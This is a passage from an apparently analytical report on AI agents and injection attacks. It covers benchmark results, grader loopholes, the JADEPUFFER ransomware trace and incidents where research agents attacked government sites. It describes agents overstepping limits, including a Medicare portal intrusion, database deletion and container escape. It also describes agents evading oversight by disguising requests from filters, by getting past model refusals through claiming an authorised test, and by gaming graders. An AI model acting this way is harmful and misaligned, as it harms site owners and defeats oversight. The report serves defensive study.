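An agent also has to interpret the reply correctly. *PentestEval* (2025), an earlier benchmark, found that models sometimes mistook unusual characters in an attack for typing mistakes and "corrected" them, which removed what triggered the flaw. It also gave models up to five rounds to repair failed attacks using feedback, but it chose attacks with syntax errors in their own code, so it tested whether a model could debug its program rather than work out a hidden query.

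Long error output can also distract an agent. When Yu and colleagues switched an agent called CyberStrikeAI from Gemini 3 Pro to GPT-5, with the attack templates available, its success rate fell from 77.1% to 64.3%. They concluded from the logs that GPT-5 lost focus when it had to process a lot of error output in the same context as its plan. Hexstrike-AI keeps error output separate from the plan and shortens long error traces, and its success rate fell by only 4.3 percentage points after the same switch.

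These tests don't show that Harbour Rooms could protect itself with longer error messages. Much of the output in such tests comes from the attacker's own tools, and the researchers compared models and designs without varying the amount of error text. An attacker can also trim long output, as Hexstrike-AI already does.

### Ordinary and blind injection

If error messages help agents, agents should find ordinary injection easier than blind injection. Three sets of results allow a comparison, and all three suggest that they do.

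| Agent and model | Ordinary SQL injection | Blind or without errors |
|---|---|---|
| Fang and colleagues' agent, GPT-4 | 4 of 5 trials | 1 of 5 trials |
| MAPTA, GPT-5, as David and Gervais report it | 5 of 6 challenges | 0 of 3 challenges |
| MAPTA, GPT-5, as Jaswal and Baghel report it | 6 of 6 challenges | 1 of 3 challenges |
| AWE, Claude Sonnet 4 | 6 of 6 challenges | 2 of 3 challenges |

The first row comes closest to a direct test of error messages. Fang and colleagues included two union attacks, and in the harder one the server returned no errors. But they don't say whether the two websites were otherwise identical, and they ran only five trials of each attack. If the attacks had been equally difficult, a gap this wide in either direction would still appear by chance about one time in five.

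The single success without error messages took 19 actions, less than half the average for the ordinary version. This doesn't show that the blind attack was easier, because the agent may have guessed well in that run. The agent could also write Python scripts, and one script can put hundreds of yes-or-no questions to a database, so it may have sent far more than 19 requests.

The two counts for MAPTA conflict, although Jaswal and Baghel say that they used the published result for each challenge. Classifying a few challenges differently as ordinary or blind can't fully explain the conflict, because the combined total also changes, from five to seven out of nine. The papers also differ on the number of command injection challenges, which is eight in one and 11 in the other. Perhaps they define the categories differently. MAPTA did worse at blind injection on either count, but with only three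 blind challenges, one more success would raise the rate by 33 percentage points.

David and Gervais attribute MAPTA's failures to difficulty with timing and with refining its inputs. AWE, which uses a fixed inference procedure with timing tests for particular databases, did better than MAPTA with a weaker model. On another practice application, AWE succeeded at blind injection 70% of the time with Claude Sonnet 4, 60% with GPT-4o and 55% with Gemini 2.0 Flash. The agent running on Kimi-K2.5 solved an exercise using only a "Welcome back" greeting, which also suggests that agents can work with very little feedback.

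Agents' difficulty with blind extraction seems to come partly from how people build them. The work is repetitive and needs careful measurement, and ordinary code does both well. An agent with a command line can also run a conventional tool such as sqlmap, which found as many flaws with query results hidden as with them visible. Hiding error messages therefore may not stop an agent from exploiting the underlying flaw.

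Scores for blind injection can also be too high. *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks* (2025) examined CVE-Bench, a benchmark built from real web flaws. Its grader accepted a timing attack if a pause command appeared anywhere in the database log. Agents could therefore pass without making the pause depend on a condition or measuring the delay, which inflated the results by 32.5%.

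### The missing experiment

A proper test of how error messages affect an agent would give the same agent the same flaw and vary how the API replies to failed requests. On a test copy of Harbour Rooms, the search endpoint might return the full database error in one setting, a generic error in another, and an identical response to every failed request in a third. The request limit, the model and the database would stay fixed. Al Wahaibi and colleagues made a similar comparison for scanners, but none of these agent studies did.

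The researchers would have to count requests as well as successes, because generic error messages might slow an agent without stopping it. They would also need many more trials than Fang and colleagues ran. They would need about 80 trials in each setting to have an 80% chance of detecting a fall in the success rate from 80% to 60% at the usual 5% significance level.

*How Reliable Are AI Attackers Against a Fixed Vulnerable Target?* (2026) reports 400 runs against one unchanged target, 100 for each of four models. Success rates varied widely between models. Gemini Flash-Lite did best at SQL injection, succeeding in 92% of its runs. In 32 runs, the agent was disrupted by errors from the model provider's overloaded service, which had nothing to do with the target's defences, and 31 of those runs ended without a successful exploit. Anyone comparing error-message settings on the target would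 have to separate such failures from the effect of the target's replies.

### Reading the scores today

These scores are not an upper limit on what agents can do at the end of 2026. GPT-4's results are almost three years old, and developers have since released stronger models than GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro, the strongest in these studies. Agents can also improve without a change of model, as the better results with AWE's inference procedure and with attack templates show.

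Agents' improvement is harder to measure because researchers keep changing the task. In *LLM-Based Agents for Software and Systems Security*, Nie, Guo and colleagues (2026) reviewed 100 peer-reviewed papers and found that their evaluation methods often cannot be compared. In studies of web attacks, for example, OpenHands scored 22.5% and Hexstrike-AI scored 90.0%. These scores do not establish a trend because the tests differed in the flaws, the information supplied, the installation work and the number of tries.

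Shortcuts in the test environment can inflate success rates. CVE-Bench used a server to check whether agents had made the target send an outside request, but agents could reach that server themselves. Success rates fell by 10% after the benchmark's reviewers blocked that route. Such mistakes are easy to make, and a capable agent may find them before the researchers do.

### What test sites leave out

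An agent that learns from error messages has to cause errors. At Harbour Rooms, its early guesses would leave malformed queries in the database log, and an engineer or an automatic rule might cut it off before it found a query that worked. On a typical test site, nobody reads the log, so the agent can fail as often as its budget allows without lowering its score.

The researchers mostly acknowledge that their tests don't fully account for defences and detection. Yu and colleagues list the lack of active defences as a limitation, and Yang and colleagues note that their success rate ignores stealth. David and Gervais excluded rate limits, which restrict how many requests a sender can make, and failures of logging and monitoring. Jaswal and Baghel say that their ten-minute limit reflects rate limits and the risk of detection, but it applies equally to careful and reckless agents. *AgentSnare*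 (2026) goes further by testing defences that deceive the attacker.

Test sites also nearly always contain a flaw. Every XBOW challenge has one, so an agent that keeps trying always has something to find. On a real website, a strange reply may just come from an ordinary bug. A benchmark that counts captured flags doesn't measure how often an agent would pursue such false leads on a secure site.

Fang and colleagues also tried their agent on about 50 real websites, choosing older ones that seemed likely to be vulnerable. GPT-4 found a flaw in one. At their average of $4.19 per run, running the agent once on each site would have cost about $209 to find that flaw, over 20 times their estimated cost of a success on the test sites.

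Unsuccessful searches have become cheaper as prices have fallen. David and Gervais also used MAPTA to examine ten popular open-source applications, which cost an average of $3.67 and took about 51 minutes each. It found 19 vulnerabilities in six of them and none in the other four. MAPTA had the source code this time, so the result doesn't show what an outsider would find through an API. It also doesn't show that the other four were secure, because nobody knew in advance how many flaws there were.

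## The JADEPUFFER database extortion

On 1 July 2026 the cloud security firm Sysdig published an unusually detailed trace of an AI agent used by a criminal operator it named JADEPUFFER. The trace shows how the agent responded when something went wrong, which researchers can observe on a test site but rarely see in a real attack. Clark (2026), in *JADEPUFFER*, calls the attack the first documented case of "agentic ransomware", an extortion in which a language model did the technical work from start to finish.

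Several times the agent ran into an obstacle and addressed it specifically in its next request. All of the published corrections happened after it had broken in through a flaw that was already public. The case is therefore evidence of how an agent adapts once inside, but not evidence that it could have discovered an injection flaw like Lilli's.

### Entry and outcome

The agent got in through Langflow, an open-source tool for building applications on top of language models. In older versions, anyone could run their own code through Langflow's endpoint for checking code, without logging in. In May 2025, more than a year earlier, the US cybersecurity agency CISA had listed the flaw as one that attackers were exploiting.

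From the Langflow server, the agent collected keys and passwords, copied Langflow's database and searched the internal network. Its main target was a separate server running MySQL and Nacos, a service that stores the settings of a company's other programs. The agent logged in to MySQL with a password for the root account, which let it send the database any command without needing SQL injection.

The agent encrypted 1,342 configuration entries, deleted the originals, left a ransom note and then deleted whole databases. According to Clark, the victim could not recover the entries even by paying, because the script displayed the encryption key once and never saved it. But the agent evidently read what its other scripts displayed, so a copy of the key could survive in the operator's records. A comment in the agent's code claimed that the data was backed up on another server, but Clark found no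 evidence of this.

### A failed login and its repair

The best-documented correction came when the agent tried to give itself an administrator account on Nacos. Nacos stores each password as a hash, a scrambled version that it uses to check what a user types in. The agent controlled Nacos's database, so it could add an account there directly, but it had to compute the password's hash itself.

It added the account at 19:34:24. At 19:34:36 it tried to log in and failed. Twelve seconds later it sent a request that tried the default Nacos account and computed a new hash for a simpler password. At 19:35:07, 31 seconds after the failed login, it sent a longer script that computed the hash by a different method, displayed the hashing library's version number, and deleted and recreated the faulty account. It logged in successfully at 19:35:18.

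Clark thinks the first script stored a blank hash. It used a second program for the hashing, which would have returned nothing if it couldn't run, leaving an account that no password could open. This fits the sequence well, but it is an inference, since the published trace doesn't include the stored hash. The final script changed both the password and the hashing method, so the successful login alone doesn't show which change mattered.

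The version number is the most informative detail because an attacker who only wants to try another password doesn't need it. Displaying it makes sense if the agent was checking whether the first script had failed to reach the library.

Clark told the news site CyberScoop that the agent "read the error" before changing its approach. His report, however, describes only a login that returned no token (the digital pass a service issues to a logged-in user). The first script, as published, would also have discarded any error text from the hashing program. The agent therefore seems to have known only that the login had failed, and to have used its next request to learn more. An empty result from the second attempt at a hash would have made the cause fairly obvious, but Clark doesn't report the result.

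The agent repeated the same loop as an attacker at Harbour Rooms would, but it got much better feedback because it could already run code. When a reply contained too little information, the agent could write its own diagnostic. SQIRL had a similar advantage because it read the database log.

### Three more corrections

On the Langflow side, the agent asked a storage API to list its contents in JSON. The API replied in XML, a text format that marks each item with named tags. The agent's next script read XML and looked for the tags that this type of storage uses. The agent corrected its mistake about the format using an ordinary reply, without any server error.

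The second correction followed a reply that named the problem. Nacos signs its login tokens with a secret key, and many installations still use a default key that has been public since 2020. The agent forged a token with the default key, received a reply containing the words "custom secret in use", and gave up on forging tokens. (Clark elsewhere lists an unchanged default key among the weaknesses that the attack relied on, which is hard to reconcile with this reply.)

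Later, a command to delete a database failed because tables elsewhere depended on it. The next script switched off MySQL's check for these dependencies, deleted the database and switched the check back on. Clark describes the failure as silent. If it was, the agent must have worked out the cause from what it knew about MySQL.

Only the token reply clearly contained an explanation. The other corrections required some knowledge of how the software normally behaves, which a language model already has.

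### Why a specific correction counts for more than a retry

Plenty of simple programs repeat a failed request, and slightly better ones work through a list of alternatives. In both cases the program would do the same thing next whatever the reply contained, so a retry is poor evidence that anything understood the failure. A correction that matches the cause is better evidence. How much better depends on a ratio:

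Strength of evidence = P(this correction | the attacker worked out the cause) ÷ P(this correction | the attacker was guessing)

Suppose ten changes look equally plausible after a failure and only one works. An attacker who has worked out the cause picks the right one almost every time, and a guesser picks it one time in ten, so the ratio of their probabilities is about ten. For a plain retry the ratio is about one, because both attackers might well retry. Four independent corrections with a ratio of ten each would give a combined ratio of 10,000.

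The real figure must be much lower. Clark picked these examples from more than 600 pieces of code that the agent sent, and doesn't report how many failures the agent met or how many it misread. Some of the fixes are also routine. A careful programmer who knew that type of storage would have written a script that expected XML from the start.

*JADEPUFFER evolves* (Clark, 2026), Sysdig's follow-up, contains what looks like a misreading. It reports that the same operator returned to the same Langflow server in July with purpose-built ransomware. The agent tried and failed to download the ransomware, then wrote a series of scripts to break out of the container, the isolated environment Langflow was running in. Each version fixed a specific fault in the one before, and the last was ready after about five and a half minutes. The agent also caused errors on purpose so that Langflow's error message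 would include the size of a file the agent had just written.

Clark's technical details suggest that the escape didn't solve the failed download, though he presents it as a clever workaround. The agent had requested the file under a slightly wrong name. Sysdig's researchers later found that the server returned "not found" for that name but supplied the file under the right one. The escape scripts tried to copy the ransomware from the same folder where the agent had just failed to find it. Unless the file arrived by a route Clark doesn't describe, the agent repaired script after script without fixing the original fault.

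The corrections are good evidence that the agent could quickly diagnose small, local failures, but much weaker evidence that it understood why its larger plan was or wasn't working.

### Was a language model in charge?

Clark offers four lines of evidence that a language model ran the first attack. The two obvious alternatives are a person typing and a script written in advance, and most of the evidence counts against only one of them.

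| Evidence | Could a person typing explain it? | Could a prewritten script explain it? |
|---|---|---|
| Throwaway code full of comments explaining each step | Unlikely | Yes, if a model wrote the script beforehand |
| Specific corrections within seconds | Hardly, at that speed | Only if the author foresaw each failure |
| A sensible response to ordinary prose planted on the target | Yes | Very unlikely |
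| A ransom note with a Bitcoin address that developer documentation uses as an example | Yes | Yes |

The corrections and the response to planted text together make a strong case. Clark doesn't reveal what the text said or what the agent did about it, only that the action made no sense unless something had read and understood the text, and that the same thing happened in sessions weeks apart. (Defenders can use such traces for detection too.)

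The Bitcoin address adds very little evidence, and Clark leaves open where it came from. A model could have reproduced it from its training data, where it would have appeared many times. But the address belongs to a live wallet that has received about 46 bitcoin, so the operator may have supplied it.

A third possibility is that a person watched the agent and approved its steps. Nineteen seconds is too short to diagnose the fault and write a 15-line script by hand, but long enough to glance at one and approve it. Records from the target can't distinguish this from an agent working alone, so they are better evidence that a model composed the attack as it went along than that nobody intervened.

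Sysdig could not identify the model behind the agent, and nobody outside the operation knows which it was. CyberScoop reported evidence that several models took part, and mentioned that the agent had accessed keys for OpenAI, Anthropic, DeepSeek and Gemini. Clark then corrected this impression in comments to TechCrunch, explaining that the keys were part of what the agent stole and don't show what was making its decisions. *Перша автономна атака ШІ програми-вимагача потребувала контролю людини* (Сизов, 2026) reports his comments in Ukrainian.

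### What the operator supplied

Clark told CyberScoop that a person set up the operation, provided its servers and chose the victim. Someone had also obtained the database credentials in an earlier compromise and handed them over, according to HSToday's *The ‘First’ AI-Run Ransomware Attack Still Needed a Human to Begin*. Sysdig's original report described the credentials' origin as unknown, and Sysdig has published nothing about the earlier compromise. This is a large gap in a story about an autonomous attacker, because the agent didn't find the root password that opened the main target.

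Sysdig hasn't seen the operator's instructions, so it is impossible to know whether the agent chose to delete the databases or was told to. The comments in its code give reasons for choosing particular databases, but a model can write plausible reasons for a choice its operator had already made.

Aaron Walton, an analyst at the security firm Expel, thinks the operator looks like an amateur. He points to the lost encryption key and the apparent lack of the operator's own Bitcoin address, Scholes (2026) reports in *The “first” fully agentic ransomware is here, but we aren’t panicking (yet)*. He also objects that people now use the name JADEPUFFER for the agent and lose sight of the person directing it. The July ransomware fits less well with the view that the operator is an amateur. It locks its encryption keys so that only the holder of a matching private key can recover them, as a competent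 extortionist would. The operator may have learned from the first attack or found better help.

It is also unclear which systems were decoys. Clark never calls the Langflow server a honeypot, but his details suggest it was one. It held planted text, he says a stolen file went into a "jail" that logged it, and the server was still vulnerable when the operator returned. If it was a honeypot, the storage API and the credentials in it were probably bait too. The agent's corrections are still evidence of its ability, since it had to respond to the replies it got. But honeypots are designed to let intruders continue, so the agent's survival there is weak evidence of how it would do on a network where someone cuts off suspicious visitors. Clark describes the database server as a victim's production system, and Sysdig hasn't named the victim.

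The agent made its repair in 31 seconds, but the whole attack took much longer. The agent spent about eight minutes just looking for a way out of the database into the system around it, and the sessions that Clark describes were weeks apart, so a defender who noticed the first one would have had time to act. Roey Eliyahu of Salt Security therefore overstates the speed of the attack when he argues, in ITPro's *It’s a marker of where extortion tradecraft is heading*, that defenders now have seconds instead of hours between the first warning and serious damage.

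### The marimo intrusion

Sysdig had recorded another intrusion on 10 May 2026. In *AI agent at the wheel*, Clark (2026) describes it as the first agent-driven intrusion his team captured. The attacker again entered through a known flaw, this time in marimo, a program for writing and running Python code in a browser. The attacker used cloud keys on that server to get a login key for a gateway server, and from there the agent copied the schema and full contents of an internal database in under two minutes. Clark says the whole attack took less than an hour, although his timeline covers almost 69 minutes.

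The agent had apparently never seen this database before. It listed the tables, opened one called "credential" eight seconds later, and then requested six tables at once. Clark argues that it was relying on a general expectation of what such a database contains, because nothing on the gateway server identified the application and the table names resemble Langflow's. That may be right, but the agent could also have picked promising names from the list of tables it had just requested.

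Either way, the agent had a working password and permission to look, so it didn't need errors to reveal the schema. It even discarded error messages while searching the gateway server for files. It kept them for its first two database queries, but capped the output at 30 and 40 lines, possibly because it had to reread everything it received.

The attacker also spread its requests over many addresses. During the cloud stage, it sent 12 requests from 11 internet addresses in 22 seconds, through a Cloudflare service that runs small programs around the world. No address sent more than two, so a rule at Harbour Rooms that blocked any address after, say, ten failed requests would never have triggered.

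The evidence that a language model was involved is weaker here than for JADEPUFFER. A stray comment in Chinese, meaning "see what else we can do", appeared among the commands, and markers split the output into sections that software could easily separate. Clark accepts that a well-written human script could show any one of the formatting signs, and he bases his conclusion on the combination. He does not report a failed step followed by a specific repair, the pattern that makes the later JADEPUFFER case persuasive.

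### The Taiwan campaign

The Israeli security firm Dream found an archive of about 1,400 of the attackers' own files from the July 2026 campaign against Taiwan's government, including the agents' plans and internal reports. According to Tenable's *The Agentic AI threat cluster*, the agents worked in 12 waves between 1 and 4 July. They started from one government portal and mapped 21 systems by reading the metadata that a shared login system publishes so that other sites can connect to it. They then compromised 85 accounts by guessing passwords from patterns based on employee numbers.

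The agents got the map from information that the login system published for legitimate developers, so it didn't depend on error messages. CodeWall's agent similarly began with Lilli's public API documentation.

SecureWorld's *Inside the First Confirmed Fully Autonomous AI Cyberattack on a Government* (2026) describes the agents pursuing a suspected SQL injection, then dismissing it after working out that they were looking at a timeout on an email server. It was one of seven false positives that they discarded. The example is useful because most benchmarks don't test whether agents can recognize false positives, but the archive records only the mistakes that the agents caught, so we can't use it to count the ones they missed.

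Dream called the attack "near-autonomous", according to CyberScoop's *Researchers observe first ‘near-autonomous’ AI attack on government target in Taiwan*, although SecureWorld's headline calls it fully autonomous. Dream also stressed that building such a system takes careful adjustment to the task. Taiwan's digital ministry described a hybrid of manual operations and agent-assisted attacks, according to Al-Monitor (2026). According to the security executive Kevin Surace, quoted by Tenable, people chose the targets, set the objectives and assembled the software. They also reportedly got round the model's refusals by telling it that the work was an authorised security test.

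Focus Taiwan's *AI agents used in cyberattacks on Taiwan government websites* reports that the ministry confirmed the attack but did not disclose where it came from. The detailed account still depends on Dream, the only firm to have published an analysis of the archive. Many of Dream's figures presumably come from the agents' own records. CodeWall's account of Lilli has the same weakness, although in the Taiwan case an outside firm recovered the files.

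The agent in a second exposed workspace achieved less. According to Unit 42, the research group of the security company Palo Alto Networks, it failed to exploit its first targets because of their restrictive settings, then searched by itself for other known flaws and drew up a new list to pursue. The agent's operator stole data from three systems, but Tenable reports that those systems were exploited manually.

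## Agents that probed websites during ordinary tasks

In the attacks on Lilli, Taiwan's government and JADEPUFFER's victim, people had directed an agent at a target. In May and June 2026, agents asked only to look up public statistics tried injection and other attacks on the websites that held the data. Most of the known attempts failed, but one of OpenAI's agents got into an Australian government server. Evidently, an agent can attack a service without a malicious operator. It is much less clear whether error messages helped any of these agents.

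### Records from a scanning service

Much of the evidence comes from urlquery.net, a security service that opens a web address for a user and records what happens. Agents used it to get around limits on their own internet access, and the nonprofit research lab Transluce found their traffic in the service's public records. *Early rogue AI agent activity and attempts to hack found on urlquery.net* (Cable, Chiu and colleagues, 2026) describes attempts on three providers of public data: the University of New Mexico's digital library (25 and 26 May), Data USA (28 May) and the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare (20 and 21 June).

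The techniques included SQL injection and path traversal, in which an attacker asks a server for files outside the folders it is supposed to share. Each time, the agents had already failed to get the data by normal means. They sent only a few attack requests. Cable and colleagues found no evidence that any of the requests worked, but couldn't rule out successes missing from the public records.

The same records contain an earlier, milder case. On 6 March, an agent looking for Thai drug-enforcement statistics began with a direct request. When that failed, it tried a service that extracts text from web pages, and then it put a small program inside a web address. The agent persisted with more elaborate methods after each failure, but there is little evidence that it diagnosed what had gone wrong, because its changes were less specific than JADEPUFFER's corrections.

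A week later, *AI Agents Targeted U.S. and Canadian Government Websites* (Cable, Chiu and colleagues, 2026) reported two further hacking attempts, both unsuccessful, one on a Canadian archive and one on a US Education Department site. It also described agents that probed other American government websites aggressively, in ways that fell short of hacking, including those of the White House, the Justice Department and several states. Some of this activity broke the sites' explicit usage policies. The researchers found no case in which an agent obtained information that wasn't already public.

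### Empty pages at Library and Archives Canada

Agents searched Library and Archives Canada for divorce records from 1905 to 1911. They sent 899 search requests on 28 May and 9 June, and 13 of those requests contained "attack payloads", text written to trigger a flaw in the search, according to The Canadian Press' *AI agent attempted to hack Library and Archives Canada* (2026). The replies were empty record pages.

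An empty page is poor feedback because it could mean that the database ran an altered query and found nothing, that the site treated the payload as a search term, or that a filter removed the payload. An agent could still learn from empty pages by comparing them, as in blind injection, but only if they differed. The agents had very little information to work from, with 13 attempts and no error text.

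About 1.4% of the agents' requests carried a payload, so nearly all of them were ordinary searches. A scanner looking for flaws would send payloads in a much higher share of its requests. The pattern fits agents that try an attack as another way to get search results.

The Canadian Centre for Cyber Security issued a statement on 29 September, the day after Transluce reported the incident to the government and almost 16 weeks after the last of the requests. According to The Canadian Press, the Centre said it was aware of possible suspicious activity by AI agents and had no indication that anyone had breached government systems.

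### Unusual state codes at the Education Department

On 17 June, agents sent more than 200,000 requests to the US Education Department's Civil Rights Data Collection, a website of school statistics. The requests included a basic SQL injection attempt, in which an agent changed a value in the request to get past the site's normal filters. In the 40 seconds before that attempt, agents had sent "a variety of unusual state ID inputs", according to the Transluce findings in Bot Mutiny's *AI Agents Probed US Education Department and Canadian Archive Sites, Researchers Say* (2026).

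Transluce considers the purpose of the odd state codes unclear without more context about the agents and their goals. They could be an example of the feedback loop, since an attacker might well send odd codes to see how a site handles bad input, then write an injection based on the replies.

The odd codes have at least two possible innocent explanations. The agents may have been looking for a code that covered the whole country, much as someone at Harbour Rooms might type "Lisboa" or "all" into the city field to see whether it works. The odd codes may also have come from a different agent. Even if the agents had spread their requests evenly over 24 hours, they would have sent more than 90 in any 40-second period, so two requests close together in the log could be unrelated.

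The order of the requests alone is weak evidence that the agent learned from error text. The site's replies would provide good evidence if they showed that an odd code produced a database error and the injection then used a detail from that error.

The task itself seems to have been harmless. The data matched a question about school counsellors and race-related bullying in DeepSearchQA, a Google benchmark that tests how well agents research hard questions. Transluce told the department about the activity on 25 September, and a spokesperson said that a review had found no evidence of an impact on services. (This is a narrower assurance than Canada's, since an intruder can read data without disrupting a service.)

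### Guessing field names at a UN agency

One case in Transluce's dataset, which its report didn't examine, more closely resembles the probing that exposed Lilli. In *OpenAI agents tried to bruteforce a UN website's API fields*, Rowan H-J (2026) examined about 16,500 scans of an API belonging to UNCTAD, the UN's trade and development agency. The agents repeatedly guessed field names to find the right endpoints and extract data from them, and they also found a way past restrictions on the API.

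The agents' methods improved between the first scan on 13 April and the last on 19 June, so each scan returned more data. The agents must have received some feedback. Unlike the agent that attacked Lilli, though, an agent that tries plausible field names until one returns trade figures has only worked out part of the schema and hasn't carried out an injection.

The agents also disguised some of their requests to get past a filter that, according to Rowan H-J, did not exist. They had apparently misread failures that had some other cause. An agent with a wrong theory about a failure can make many requests based on it, and a clearer error message might have corrected the theory sooner. The disguises also count against the view that these agents simply didn't know about limits, because an agent that hides a request from a filter is acting as though the filter would forbid it.

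### Access to the Australian Medicare portal

An OpenAI model reached four Australian government systems in June, according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI's agent got into a Medicare portal in June* (2026). The published details mostly concern two websites where the outcomes differed, which explains some of the confusion about whether the agent got in. The attempts that Transluce saw at the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare appear to have failed. The best-documented intrusion was into the Medicare Statistics Reporting Service, a public tool for producing reports on health spending that is run by a different agency, Services Australia.

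Australia's prime minister, Anthony Albanese, announced the intrusion on 23 September, saying that an OpenAI agent had gained unauthorised access to non-public files after getting around blocks that had repeatedly stopped its requests. Two days later, *Doubts grow over claims OpenAI agent hacked Australian Medicare portal* (Martin, 2026) questioned whether the agent had needed to hack anything. Archived copies of the portal's code showed that the portal sent visitors to a guest endpoint that required no login. The same code may have published the "internal" file names that Albanese mentioned. The files that the agent had supposedly written to the server could have been chart images, which the portal generated whenever someone requested a chart.

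This challenge was reasonable when neither side had explained the technique, but the evidence since then mostly goes against it. On 28 September, OpenAI admitted in *How we will do better for Australia* (2026) that its models had accessed Australian government websites in ways "they were not authorised to" during internal training and evaluation. An earlier email from the company to Services Australia, quoted in Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026), is stronger evidence. According to the email, the model used the public reporting interface to run commands on the server. It read parts of internal program files and settings, obtained a list of files, and created a small test file and read it back.

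The agent gained access, almost certainly by exploiting a real flaw. The test file is hard to explain as a chart image. Attackers create a small file and read it back to check that a command ran. Services Australia's security team also confirmed on 15 September that the vulnerability existed. The open guest endpoint probably explains how the agent reached the interface without a password, but not how it got the server to carry out its instructions.

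This part of OpenAI's account is credible because the company had little reason to exaggerate the intrusion. OpenAI said in the email that it found no evidence that the model had accessed patient-level records, personal information or credentials, but this deserves more caution because it comes from the company's own review.

The intrusion counts as injection in the broad sense, but OpenAI didn't say in its email whether the injected instructions were SQL or whether an error message helped the agent write them. Albanese's remark about repeated refusals suggests the agent received many unhelpful replies before it found a way in, which is at least consistent with the loop.

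The accounts mostly agree on dates after adjusting for time zones. Information Age puts the breach between about 4 and 5 a.m. on 19 June in eastern Australia, which was still 18 June in universal time, the date that Bot Mutiny gives. But Information Age reports that the agent turned to the Medicare portal after its attempts on the Institute of Health and Welfare failed, whereas Transluce dates those attempts to 20 and 21 June, after the breach. Either one of the dates is wrong or agents tried the institute at least twice. If they returned to the institute after one of them had found the Medicare flaw, the later attempts were probably part of a different run.

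OpenAI had documented the incident internally by 12 August but did not email Services Australia until 10 September, 84 days after the intrusion. Services Australia learned of the intrusion from that email, not from its own monitoring. OpenAI says it wanted to finish its investigation first and should have shared its preliminary findings sooner.

### Which incidents belong to OpenAI

News coverage has tended to merge these cases into one story about OpenAI's agents. The evidence for its involvement varies a lot.

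| Target | Dates in 2026 | Outcome | Link to OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medicare statistics portal | 18 June (universal time) | Access gained | OpenAI confirms it |
| Australian Institute of Health and Welfare | 20–21 June | No evidence of success | Transluce links it to agents that OpenAI has confirmed as its own |
| Data USA | 28 May | No evidence of success | The same link |
| University of New Mexico | 25–26 May | No evidence of success | No direct link |
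| UNCTAD | 13 April–19 June | Agents got past API restrictions | Rowan H-J considers it highly likely |
| Library and Archives Canada | 28 May and 9 June | Failed | Transluce does not confidently attribute it |
| US Education Department | 17 June | Failed | Transluce does not confidently attribute it |

The links in the middle of the table depend on a "swarm", a large group of agents that left one another messages on a little-known German wiki. OpenAI has confirmed that these agents were its own. Cable and colleagues connect the swarm to Data USA and the Australian institute through shared targets, tactics and timing. For the UNCTAD link, Rowan H-J had access logs from a second wiki. Of the 54 internet addresses that agents used there for UNCTAD-related activity, 45 had also been used to edit the German wiki. This overlap is fairly strong evidence, although the addresses belonged to Microsoft's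 Azure cloud, which has many other customers.

OpenAI told Martin that much of the activity in Transluce's first report overlapped with cases it was already investigating, and that it had contacted the two affected American organisations. This is nearly an admission about Data USA and New Mexico, though "much of" allows for exceptions.

The evidence linking the North American government cases to OpenAI is weaker still. Transluce considers the tactics consistent with incidents attributed to OpenAI, but several developers train agents on similar tasks, and anyone can run a published benchmark. In a post of 14 October, listed in Transluce's *Incident Investigations*, a volunteer found that models from the MiniMax, GLM and Grok families had tried to get past registration and bot checks at the US Environmental Protection Agency during benchmark runs, but did not establish that any had succeeded.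 A benchmark question in the traffic therefore helps to identify the agent's task but not the company behind it.

### Persistence learned in training

One explanation for the attacks is that training taught the agents not to give up. A developer might reward an agent for giving the right answer to a research question without checking how it found the answer. Suppose a right answer earns 1 point and anything else earns 0. Once ordinary searching has failed, an honest report that the data is unavailable earns nothing. An attack that works one time in a hundred earns 0.01 points on average. The attack is then the better choice unless the developer penalises attempts by more than 0.01 points on average:

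Attack pays if P(attack finds the answer) × reward > P(developer notices) × penalty

If nobody looks for attacks, the right-hand side is zero, and even an attack that is very unlikely to succeed is worth trying. This is a toy model, not a description of OpenAI's training, but it shows how a developer could teach an agent to attack websites without wanting it to.

In November 2025, agents may have used urlquery.net only to look things up. By March 2026 they were finding creative ways around access limits, and by May and June they were attempting attacks. Cable and colleagues think this progression is consistent with agents learning the behaviour over one or more training runs, but say it doesn't prove it.

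I would put it more weakly than that.

There is little evidence from November, and it may involve different agents. A change of tasks or a newer model could also produce the same trend. The heavier traffic fell sharply on the same day as the swarm's activity on the wiki, so it seems more likely that someone ended a run than that the agents changed their habits.

OpenAI refers to "training and evaluation" without saying which of the two produced the Medicare intrusion. The difference matters because a successful attack during training could be rewarded, which would make the model more likely to attack again. An evaluation normally only measures the model, so a successful attack there would not change its later behavior.

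### Misreading what is permitted

The other explanation is that the agents didn't recognise the limits they met. They were looking for public data on public websites, often through endpoints that needed no login. Suppose a customer asks an agent for the average price of a room in Lisbon, and Harbour Rooms' search returns an empty list. The agent may treat this as a technical fault and keep changing the request until it returns something. Developers want this behaviour from agents that repair failed queries inside a company, where the agents have permission to explore.

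The Medicare portal's own code directed visitors to the guest endpoint, so an agent that followed it there had done nothing odd. Fortune (2026) reports that independent researchers found unauthorised actions on other sites by agents that OpenAI seems to have built. In one case, agents reused exposed API keys to fetch public FBI crime statistics. An API key identifies an approved user, but an agent might assume that anybody may use a key it finds in public.

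Misreading does not explain the attacks themselves well, though. A language model that can write an SQL injection was almost certainly trained on many texts that describe people using it to break into databases. The Medicare portal had repeatedly refused the agent, if Albanese's account is right, and the UNCTAD agents disguised their requests. These agents seem to have carried on despite noticing a limit, or imagining one.

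The two explanations can both be true. Training that rewards only answers gives an agent no reason to learn the limits of its permission, so it may treat a refusal as the same kind of problem as a typo. On present evidence, persistence explains more of the behaviour than misreading does, but the source of that persistence is still unknown.

### What the logs cannot show

A log of requests doesn't include the agent's instructions or reasoning. Without the instructions, it is unclear whether the agents disobeyed a developer who had told them to stay within each site's rules, or whether the developer had mentioned only the question to answer, which would make the attacks closer to an oversight by the developer. Any claim that an agent attacked a site deliberately is also an inference from the requests, since the log doesn't show its reasoning.

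The public records are also a biased sample. They cover agents that went through a scanning service or a web archive, often after running into trouble. An agent that found its answer on the first try, or gave up without attacking, would rarely appear in them. Nobody can therefore use these records to work out how often an agent with an ordinary task attacks a site.

The share of runs that led to an attack could be tiny. OpenAI's retrospective review covered "billions of agent evaluation and training runs", according to Information Age. If one run in ten million led to an attack, a billion runs would produce a hundred attacks. The total number of attacks matters more than the rate to a company like Harbour Rooms, because it receives requests from everybody's agents and has no say in how their developers train them.

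### Experiments with a broken path

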